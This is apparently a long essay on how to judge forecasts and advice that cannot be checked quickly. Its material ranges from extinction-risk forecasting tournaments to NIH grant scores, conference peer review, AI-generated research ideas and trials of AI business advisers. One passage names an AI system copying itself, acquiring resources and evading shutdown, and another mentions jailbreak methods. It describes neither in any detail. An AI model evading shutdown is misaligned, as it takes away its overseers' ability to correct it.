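Suppose that AI has not caused human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 1 − 0.0038 = 0.9962, and the experts gave it 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. To find how strongly an observation favours one estimate over another, we divide the probability that each gave to it:

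0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

Someone who began with equal confidence in the two estimates would, if humanity survived the 78 years, end with 50.7% confidence in the superforecasters' estimate and 49.3% in the experts'. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in the superforecasters' favor would require observing about 112 separate worlds like ours, all of which survive. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point without the arithmetic, and adds that the participants were clever enough to realize this, so they had little to gain by distorting their answers.

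If AI does cause extinction, the evidence is much stronger, favouring the experts by 0.03/0.0038, or about 8 to 1. But at most a few thousand people would be left, so it is unlikely that anyone would score the forecasts.

If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, many people would survive who could compare the forecasts with the outcome. The tournament's experts gave such a catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 2.13%. Its occurrence would favour the experts by 0.12/0.0213, or about 5.6 to 1, while its absence by 2100 would favour the superforecasters by only 0.9787/0.88, or about 1.1 to 1. Informative feedback would therefore arrive only after the disaster that the forecasts were meant to help prevent.

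AI won an Olympiad gold medal within three years of the tournament. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. That is much stronger evidence than a century of survival would provide, but it concerns how fast AI improves, not whether it will kill everyone.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already concluded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. Researchers have since tried several ways to evaluate long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes.

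### Predicting what other forecasters will say

The tournament rewarded forecasts on distant questions using a method from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). In this method, organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. If forecasters expect the other team to research the question carefully and answer well, their best strategy is to do the same.

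Karger and Monrad's group tested this method on questions that had answers. They randomly assigned about 1,500 members of the public to one of three conditions. People rewarded for predicting others' forecasts were as accurate as those rewarded for their own accuracy, and both groups did better than a control group with neither incentive. The researchers then had superforecasters use the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt, so these rankings could not have been scored for accuracy.

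Forecasters could also cheat by all being lazy in the same way. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Answering zero takes no effort, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If all three give the same one of these answers, none of them can gain by changing it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the work too.

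Another problem is that a forecaster who alone knows a fact gains nothing by using it, since the other team won't know it. The researchers' remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that whoever finds it also convinces the rest of the team, because one person's answer hardly moves a median.

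Shared error is harder to deal with. The researchers address it by recruiting people with good forecasting records, who have less reason to suspect one another of bias, but nobody has a good record on human extinction. In 1880, a physicist who believed in the luminiferous aether would have predicted other physicists' opinions of it extremely well, and this method would have rewarded those predictions generously even though the aether does not exist.

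In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five experts. If people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events, this is a reason to favour low estimates. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may reflect how well they know each other.

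### Near-term questions that divide the camps

Another approach is to find a question that will resolve soon and that divides the two camps for the same reasons that 2100 does. The answer could then shift at least one camp's view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 looking for such questions. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were experts who were very concerned about AI. The institute picked people with strongly opposed views, so the study's figures are further apart than the tournament's. They also cover an irreversible collapse of civilisation, not only extinction.

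The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing public and political attention to AI risk, not to anything the sceptics had said. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock.

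A forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold once a question resolves, weighted by the chance of each answer. If *c* is the near-term event and *X* the catastrophe, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*c*) × *P*(*X* given *c*) + (1 − *P*(*c*)) × *P*(*X* given not *c*)

The institute gives an example of a concerned participant who starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. The participant will lower their estimate to 6.2% if the event happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. This question is fairly informative by the study's standards.

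One of the best questions for both sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Karger says in the interview that the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if this happened. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so by the formula their estimate should fall to about 0.09% if it doesn't happen. For the median pair of participants, the answer would shrink the disagreement by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

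The institute suspects that no single question could do much better, because people who agreed on what would change their minds, and on how likely it was, would already disagree less. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, both common topics in arguments about AI risk, turned out to be weak tests.

The two camps were much closer about the distant future. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing,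 and a 2100 deadline makes the camps look further apart than they are overall.

### Checking forecasts for contradictions

Some forecasting errors can be detected before any outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a treaty will pass by 2040 and a 70% chance that it won't. A trader could sell the forecaster a bet that pays £1 on each outcome at those prices, collect £1.10 and pay out £1 whatever happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a 2024 paper on AI systems that produce probabilities, builds an "arbitrage metric" on this idea. Each check pairs a logical relation between questions with a rule that the answers must satisfy, and the score is zero only if they do. Researchers can run thousands of these checks in a day, on questions about any year.

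The tournament's figures for AI pass the obvious checks, since each camp's estimates rise from 2030 to 2100 and neither camp thinks extinction more likely than catastrophe. The superforecasters' figures for individual causes of extinction fit less well with their figure for the total. Their medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war, 0.012% from diseases and 0.0043% from natural causes such as asteroids. These add up to 0.47%, but when the organisers asked separately about extinction from any cause, the median was 1%. More than half of the total has no named cause. Other causes could explain the gap, and medians of separate questions need not add up, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other. But the gap is larger than the estimate for AI, which suggests that these very small figures are rough.

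Even a perfect result would not settle the main dispute, because a person who says 0.38% and a person who says 3% can each hold a complete and consistent set of beliefs.

### Testing AI forecasters on the past

Researchers can score an AI system's forecasts of past events immediately, but the system may already have read about the outcomes, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work. Recent papers try to detect this leakage instead. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a model's explanation of its forecast into separate claims and works out when each became known. Its system, TimeSPEC, then builds the forecast only from claims it has verified were known early enough. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) measures the leakage and adjusts the scores for it. Filtering claims should remove the most obvious cases, in which a model recites the outcome. But a model that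 knows the outcome could still pick out older facts that point to it, and those facts would pass the date check.

The choice of test questions can also reveal information about the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down in 2024. Before the shutdown, people could reasonably have asked many questions about how it would do in 2025. But researchers who write test questions from 2025 news reports will find few articles about the company and so write few questions about it. Most companies in the test will therefore have survived, and a model could score well by assuming that they did. Search results can reveal later events in a similar way. One search restricted to earlier dates returned an article on how the American Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the Capitol on 6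 January 2021.

*Pitfalls* recommends using only questions for which researchers could have confirmed every possible answer at the time of the test. This sensible rule excludes questions about human extinction. If someone asks an AI system in 2026 whether humanity survived to 2020, the fact that they can ask shows that it did. Tests on past events may show how well AI systems forecast wars, prices or inventions, but they can't include any case of extinction, the event that the tournament was about.

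### What the answers of 2030 could show

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and covers global temperature, the cost of clean hydrogen, spending on computer research, the use of nuclear weapons and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result favours the experts by 9 to 1, and if not, it favours the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91). Most questions from the 22-person study also resolve then.

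These results will extend the record from about three years to eight. They could show that one group was consistently better at forecasting AI, and that the 2025 results on AI benchmarks were not due to chance. The organisers can also check again whether accurate forecasters hold different views on long-run risk. A clear link would be the best evidence so far on whose estimates deserve more weight, but it would still be indirect. Kahneman and Klein warn that skill at one task often doesn't carry over to a related one, so a forecaster who is accurate over eight years may not be accurate over eighty.

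If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, that will be very weak evidence about which group forecast better. Superforecasters gave a catastrophe by that year a 0.01% chance and experts gave it 0.35%, so its absence would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.003 to 1.

Faster AI progress wouldn't resolve the disagreement either. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI systems can replace human labour entirely. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high as the superforecasters'. The remaining dispute is mostly about what such systems would do once they exist, and the 2030 questions will provide little evidence on that unless an AI system does something alarming by then.

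## Research proposals scored before and after the work was done

Funding agencies have thousands of cases to learn from, far more than the very few available to forecasters of war and extinction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, awarded more than 130,000 standard project grants between 1980 and 2008. Panels of scientists scored each proposal before the work began, and the resulting papers are public. If experts can tell in advance which research will succeed, the proposals they scored higher should have produced better results.

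### Review scores at the NIH

The NIH assigns each application by topic to one of about 200 committees. One to three members read it closely and propose scores. The committee rejects nearly half of its applications without discussion. It debates the rest, and every member then scores those anonymously. The NIH averages the scores and converts the average into a percentile rank among the applications that committee saw in the same year, with 0 as the best. Its institutes then fund the best-ranked applications until the money runs out.

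In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the ranks of 137,215 funded grants with their results. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those papers had received through 2013, and the patents that drew on them. A committee's ranks could match the results just because it favoured famous applicants, whose papers attract citations anyway. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same committee had ranked in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, degrees and institution. Any remaining link between rank and results would suggest that the committee had learned something from the proposal that wasn't in the applicant's CV.

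A link did remain. For each percentile point in the wrong direction, a grant's expected citations shrank by a factor of *e*^−0.0158, or about 1.6%. The ranks had a standard deviation of 10.17 points, and over that distance the factor is

*e*^(−0.0158 × 10.17) ≈ 0.85

which means about 15% fewer citations. The same difference in rank went with 7% fewer papers, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year. Critics had complained that panels play safe and turn down the projects most likely to be influential. The last figure is evidence against them, at least among grants that got funded.

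*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Many of the grants ranked worse than 40 and would not be competitive today, because NIH institutes seldom fund anything beyond the 20th percentile and some stop near the 10th. Panels now have to choose among good proposals, so Fang's team kept only the 102,740 grants ranked 20 or better. Among these, rank accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If we draw one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better rank about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect rank of zero, 334 produced no citations.

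The two findings are compatible. In Li and Agha's data, the average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 43 citations, while the standard deviation across grants was 574. A difference of that size is clear in an average over thousands of grants, but it is very small compared with the usual variation between individual grants. An agency with a large budget therefore gains something from panels that are right slightly more often than chance, but a panel choosing between two good proposals still has little reason to be confident in its choice.

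The reanalysis was a rough test because Fang and colleagues could not adjust citations for the year of the award, and older grants had decades longer to collect them. But better adjustment would probably not make the panels' scores look more predictive. Li and Agha's own adjustments weakened the link between scores and citations, with worse scores associated with 19% fewer citations before adjustment and 15% fewer after.

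Citations are also only a proxy. *Research Funding*, an article that argues for awarding grants partly by lottery, concedes that the question of what research should produce "does not have a simple answer" and treats publications and their citations as one measurable outcome. Li and Agha would have liked to link grants to patients' health and survival but considered those measures too difficult to construct for their study.

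### The proposals nobody carried out

Li and Agha looked only at funded grants because money helps a laboratory produce papers, so an unfunded proposal would look worse than a funded one even if the ideas were equally good. But the NIH funded only 14% of applications in 2013, so most of a panel's judgments have no outcome to check them against.

Two panels could each rank 100 proposals, fund the best 14, and find that the better-ranked of the 14 do somewhat better. Even if one panel had rejected nothing important and the other had rejected three proposals that would have opened new fields, their records would be identical, and no statistical adjustment could tell them apart. Li and Agha think it unlikely that the NIH systematically rejects work of high potential, because better ranks went with more influential papers among the grants it funded. That is a fair inference about proposals just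 below the cut-off, but a much weaker one about an unusual proposal that a panel misunderstands and ranks near the bottom.

About 1% of the funded grants had ranks worse than 50, usually because an official had made an exception. These grants did better than their ranks suggested, and within this small group, those with worse ranks tended to have more citations. Because officials had picked them by hand, the result shows that someone could find good proposals among the badly ranked ones, but not how many good ones remained.

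Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers should only identify the top 20% of applications, and that the agency should then choose among these by lottery or according to its priorities. The Health Research Council of New Zealand already uses a lottery for one type of grant. A lottery would save reviewers' time and let the agency measure the effect of funding by comparing later results for winners and losers, who would differ only by luck. But it wouldn't show how the other 80% would have done with funding. To learn that, an agency would have to fund some proposals its reviewers had rejected, and explain this to applicants who had scored better and got nothing.

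### Two committees, the same papers

A finished paper should be easier to judge than a proposal, since it includes the results. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how its reviewers judge finished papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the 2014 organisers sent about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger test in 2021, with 882 papers. The reviewers didn't know that a second committee was reading the same paper.

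In 2021 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. They accepted 22.7% on average, so if they had chosen at random they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35.1%

of papers. Their judgments were therefore better than a lottery, but closer to one than to full agreement. For authors the more telling figure is that half of the papers one committee accepted (50.6%) were ones the other turned down. In 2014 it was 49.5%.

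The two committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One marked 29 papers for special presentation and the other marked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced about one. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, which is a concern for funding agencies that accept one application in seven or ten.

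If each paper had one right verdict, one of the experiment's two committees was wrong whenever they disagreed, so the average committee was wrong about at least 11.5% of papers. The true figure could be much higher, since the committees could also agree and both be wrong. But there may be no single right verdict. When the organisers asked authors to rank their own submissions, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time. They knew the work as well as anyone could, so more information would probably not have resolved their disagreements.

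### Papers that wake up late

Waiting to see which committee was right can take decades, because some papers go unnoticed for that long. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in pea plants in 1866, and biologists paid them little attention until 1900. Researchers who study citations call such a paper a Sleeping Beauty, a term that the Dutch researcher Anthony van Raan introduced. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) describes his three measures: how long a paper sleeps, how few citations it receives each year while asleep, and how many it receives in the four years after it wakes.

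Models of how citations accumulate can't predict these cases, because in all of them a paper either starts to gather citations early or never gathers many. Still, most neglected papers stay neglected, so an early citation count will usually rank papers roughly correctly. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites van Raan's earlier finding that a neglected paper's chance of later gathering citations falls rapidly the longer the neglect lasts.

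Citation counts miss the papers that a funder of unconventional research hopes to find. Li and Agha's citation data ended in 2013, so papers from a 2008 grant had five years at most to be written and cited. A grantee whose work was ignored for decades, as Mendel's was, would appear in the data as a failure. Waiting longer would catch some of these cases, but in the meantime citation counts can't distinguish an important neglected paper from one that deserves its neglect, because neither has been cited.

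### Ideas before and after the experiment

An experiment can avoid both the missing outcomes and the decades of delay if the research takes only a few months to carry out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* for ideas in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In an earlier study, reviewers who didn't know who had written each idea preferred those from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to those from experts. Si's team then tested whether the AI's ideas also led to better research.

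They recruited researchers, asked which topics each preferred, and assigned each of them one idea on such a topic at random. Forty-three people finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method itself. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

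| Measure | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work was done, but lower on every measure afterward. The study's firmest result is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because with 43 projects it could be due to chance. A funder who relied on the first scores would have backed the AI's ideas and, at best, gained nothing.

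Si and colleagues looked for the cause. Six AI ideas had included recruiting people to judge the results, which reviewers liked, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save money and time. Excluding those six ideas made no real difference. The reviewers' comments offer a better explanation. Before the work was done, many reviewers assumed an idea would succeed when they scored it, and one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

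The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty, which is harder to explain because an idea's originality doesn't depend on whether it works. Changes in the novelty score had a correlation of 0.81 with changes in the overall score. Reviewers may have looked harder for earlier work once they had a complete paper, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else. If the results did affect their opinion of novelty, even the scores given after the work are a somewhat unreliable measure of the idea.

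The result about the AI's ideas concerns a model that developers have long since surpassed, but the study's test of the reviewers is less dated. The correlation between an idea's overall score before the work and its score afterwards was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Disagreement between reviewers would keep any such correlation well below 1, but the two NeurIPS committees' scores for finished papers had a correlation of 0.59. With so few projects, the estimates are very rough. Standard 95% intervals run from about −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ideas and from −0.48 to 0.32 for the AI ones, so the reviewers may have had some foresight that the study was too small to detect.

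All of the ideas were new ways of writing prompts for language models, which suited a three-month project. Only one person tried each idea, so a good idea could have failed because it was carried out badly. The final score was still an opinion of a four-page paper, formed soon after the paper was finished. It reflected whether the idea had worked and whether the write-up was convincing, but it was too early to measure any effect on later research.

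### Predicting which idea will win

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) compared methods by their results on benchmarks, or standard tests, instead of by reviewers' opinions. They took pairs of methods with the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a language model into breaking its rules, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The winner was the method that came out ahead on more of them. The team drew the pairs from published conference papers, removed ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks, and had students check the test examples against the original papers. That left 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 for training.

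They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. In every test pair, at least one idea had appeared after the model's training data ended. The system picked the winner 77% of the time. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time scored about 50%. That score may understate their ability, because an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the same winner when the two ideas were swapped. Random guessing would have scored 25% under this rule.

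Twenty-five human experts judged 45 of the pairs, with five experts per pair. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29. Even when Wen's team picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the results, the humans got only 27 right. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgment, much less than a researcher would spend before committing months to an idea. But NIH and conference reviewers are busy too, and quick judgments like these decide much of which research gets done.

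The hardest test used unpublished work so that the model could not have already seen the results. Wen and colleagues paired new ideas from the execution study with the existing methods they were meant to improve on. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. The lower score also suggests that the 77% may be too optimistic for truly new ideas. Published papers are a filtered sample, since methods that fail usually don't get published.

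The team tested whether the system relied on superficial clues by attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and by separating the cases in which the longer description won from those in which it lost. The system held up fairly well, while the human experts were often misled by impressive mathematics in ideas that didn't work. Nobody can say what the system relies on instead. When Wen's team trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy dropped from 77% to 48%. A researcher who uses the accurate version therefore gets a verdict with no argument to inspect, and its record is the only reason to trust it.

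That record can grow quickly, and work on such predictors has continued. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its outcomes from a website that ranked methods by benchmark results. It reports that small models trained on comparisons between ideas predict these outcomes as well as or better than the leading general models. Small models need little enough compute that they can be applied to thousands of ideas. The paper covers only language processing and does not measure whether researchers who use such a model end up with better projects.

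### One idea and a whole direction

A benchmark comparison has most of the properties that Wei lists for tasks that are easy to verify. Everyone agrees on which number is higher, many people can run comparisons at once, and the result arrives in weeks. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 194 independent judgments to tell an adviser who is right 60% of the time from a guesser. At 103 hours per idea, that is about 20,000 hours, or ten years for one person, but 194 people could do it in three months.

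Suppose the adviser recommends whole research directions instead, and each takes a team of five people ten years to explore. The same test would need 9,700 person-years, and no amount of money would shorten the ten years by much, because the later experiments in a direction depend on the earlier ones. The advice would also be harder to score. A direction consists of hundreds of ideas that people think of along the way, and a good team will abandon the bad ones and find better ones. Critics can therefore blame the team if the direction fails, and even after a success nobody knows what the same people would have achieved in another direction.

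Adding up benchmark results for individual ideas isn't enough to judge a research direction. In the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, often did no better than rival methods on standard tests. A predictor trained on those results would have correctly favored the rivals in many near-term comparisons, but it would have badly misjudged the next twenty years.

This matters for one of the uses Wen and colleagues have in mind, training AI systems to generate ideas, using the predictor's output as the reward. Such a system would learn to propose ideas predicted to win on existing benchmarks. Some of those ideas would be valuable, but the system would get no reward for an idea that loses now and leads to important work later, or for one that no existing benchmark can measure.

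### More hypotheses than anyone can test

AI systems now produce ideas much faster than people can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) drew on records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). The scientists also reported spending substantial time checking AI's output.

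These are scientists' own estimates, and a longer list of hypotheses may not contain more good ones. The explanation is still plausible, because AI speeds up reading, coding and analysis more than physical experiments, leaving more work waiting for the laboratory. Buntz (2025), in *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, reports a similar view from Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist who works on one of Google's AI research assistants. She said the constraint was starting to move from running experiments to choosing which ones to run.

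Scientists also use AI to help choose what to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when they were developing a particular question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. Help with an existing question is easier to check, because the scientist already knows the subject and will soon run the experiment. Neither the scientist nor the model has much of a track record with advice about which direction to pursue.

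A longer backlog makes the quality of that choice more important. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year, and AI raises the supply from 40 to 200. The laboratory used to test half of its ideas and now tests a tenth. If scores and true value both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the chosen hypotheses will on average be better than the whole pool by

*r* × *i*

standard deviations, where *i* is 0.80 for the top half and 1.75 for the top tenth. A perfect judge would gain 0.80 from the short list and 1.75 from the long one. A judge whose scores were as weakly related to value as the NIH's best ranks were to citations, with a correlation of about 0.09, would gain 0.07 and 0.16. The extra hypotheses help both judges, but the weak judge leaves nine-tenths of the possible benefit in the backlog.

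The laboratory won't notice this loss if it tests only the ideas its reviewers or its AI model rank highest. It will learn how often those ideas succeed but, like the NIH, nothing about the rest. A laboratory that picked two of its 20 tests at random from the bottom of the list would gradually find out whether the ranking predicted success. Most of those tests would probably fail, and someone would have to defend spending a tenth of the budget on them.

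## Business and national strategy: advice that could be tested and advice that could not

A laboratory can check its ranking of ideas by testing a few that it ranked low, but a company that cuts its prices on a consultant's advice can't also see what would have happened at the old prices. If sales then rise by 10%, the consultant will probably take the credit, even though sales might have risen by 15% without the cut.

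### The missing comparison

Suppose a firm would earn a profit of *Y*₁ if it followed a piece of advice and *Y*₀ if it didn't. The effect of the advice is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, but the firm sees only one of the two figures. Comparing its profit before and after the advice doesn't isolate the effect, because demand, costs and competitors also change. Comparing the firm with others that took no advice can also mislead, since firms that hire consultants may be unusually ambitious or unusually close to bankruptcy.

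A randomised trial supplies the comparison for a group of firms. Researchers randomly choose which firms get the advice, so the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. The average profit of the firms without advice then estimates what the advised firms would have earned on average without it. The difference in average profit between the groups estimates the average of *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, but it doesn't show whether the advice helped any particular firm.

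### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, describe a trial of this kind with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from fast-food joints to poultry farms. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. After three rounds of surveys in 2023, the team gave 322 of the owners access to an AI adviser over WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year, and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The team had instructed it to tailor its advice to Kenya, so an owner who needed capital would be told about family loans and informal savings groups rather than venture capital.

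The other 318 owners got standard business guides. Any help might prompt owners to think harder about their business, or to report better figures to please the researchers, so the guides were meant to have the same side effects without being much use. Hardly anyone used them, and only one owner mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business.

In Otis and colleagues' appendix, average monthly profit rose 37% among owners with the AI adviser, from 19,010 to 25,987 shillings, and 28% among owners with the guides, from 20,097 to 25,699 shillings. The two groups ended up about 1% apart. Without the second group, the whole 37% rise could have been credited to the adviser. On the study's main measure, which combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit, the average effect was too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.32).

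That average combined two opposite effects. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses started below the median in performance did nearly 10% worse because of the AI adviser, while the stronger half may have gained more than 15%. The harm is better established (*p* = 0.02) than the benefit (*p* = 0.09), after a correction for testing several effects at once. The team had registered this comparison in advance, so it didn't find the pattern by trying one subgroup after another.

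Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker businesses tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising. Stronger ones picked suggestions that suited their circumstances, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted. This explanation is less certain than the effects, because the researchers randomly assigned the adviser, but the businesses chose which suggestions to follow. A price cut might also do more damage to a firm that is already short of cash.

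If experts had graded the AI's answers instead, they would probably have given both groups' answers similar marks and missed the harm, because whether the advice helped or hurt depended on the person choosing from it.

The trial followed the owners for only about two months after they got the adviser, and it relied on the profits they reported. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a newer model might offer fewer harmful suggestions. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the adviser cost only a few dollars per participant, and that human coaches might help owners choose among its suggestions. A similar trial could test whether coaches help.

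### Later studies of AI advice

A more recent experiment, *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), scored students' business plans, which takes less time than measuring profit. Students at four sites wrote the plans, some after practising with an AI tool called Vantage. The 36 who had used it scored 67.6% on average and the 16 who hadn't scored 60.5%, a difference with a *p*-value just under the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.047). These scores are a proxy for business success and may be a poor one, because reviewers' scores for AI research ideas were a poor guide to how those ideas turned out, and a business plan is also an idea that nobody has carried out yet.

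The Kenyan pattern fits other experiments. *Verified, not generated* (2026) compares studies in which AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers with studies in which it widened the gap or did harm. Weaker performers gained most when the AI supplied expertise they lacked, or when its output was reliably good. For example, novice customer-support agents improved most with an assistant trained on successful agents' conversations. AI did harm when users had to decide for themselves what to accept. On one task beyond the model's ability, management consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

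The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reports that AI did more to encourage people to start businesses if they had no managerial experience. That doesn't contradict the Kenyan result, since an adviser can persuade a novice to open a shop and then give advice the novice can't evaluate. The review also found that some entrepreneurs avoided trusting AI too much by checking its evidence, considering other scenarios and comparing its answers with established frameworks.

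### Consultants in Indian textile mills

Human consultants have faced a similar test over a much longer period. In 2008 economists hired an international consultancy to advise 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai. The firms wove cotton cloth in 28 plants and averaged about 270 employees. The consultants recommended 38 practices that were standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording defects by type and servicing looms before they broke down.

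The economists divided the firms at random. Plants in both groups received a one-month diagnosis and a list of recommendations, but only the treatment plants got four more months of help carrying them out. The trial therefore compared advice plus help with advice alone. By August 2010, the share of the practices in use had risen by 38 percentage points at the treatment plants and by 12 points at the control plants.

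Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, report that the practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. They estimated that annual profit rose by about $325,000 per plant, roughly doubling. The Innovation Growth Lab puts the cost at $75,000 per treatment plant at a half-price research rate, so the advice would soon have paid for itself even at full price.

Many people asked whether the changes would last. At one leading consultancy where two of the researchers had worked, the common view was that such improvements survived for about three years. The team went back in 2017, and Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, give these average shares of the 38 practices in use:

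| Plants | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control | 28% | 40% | 32% |

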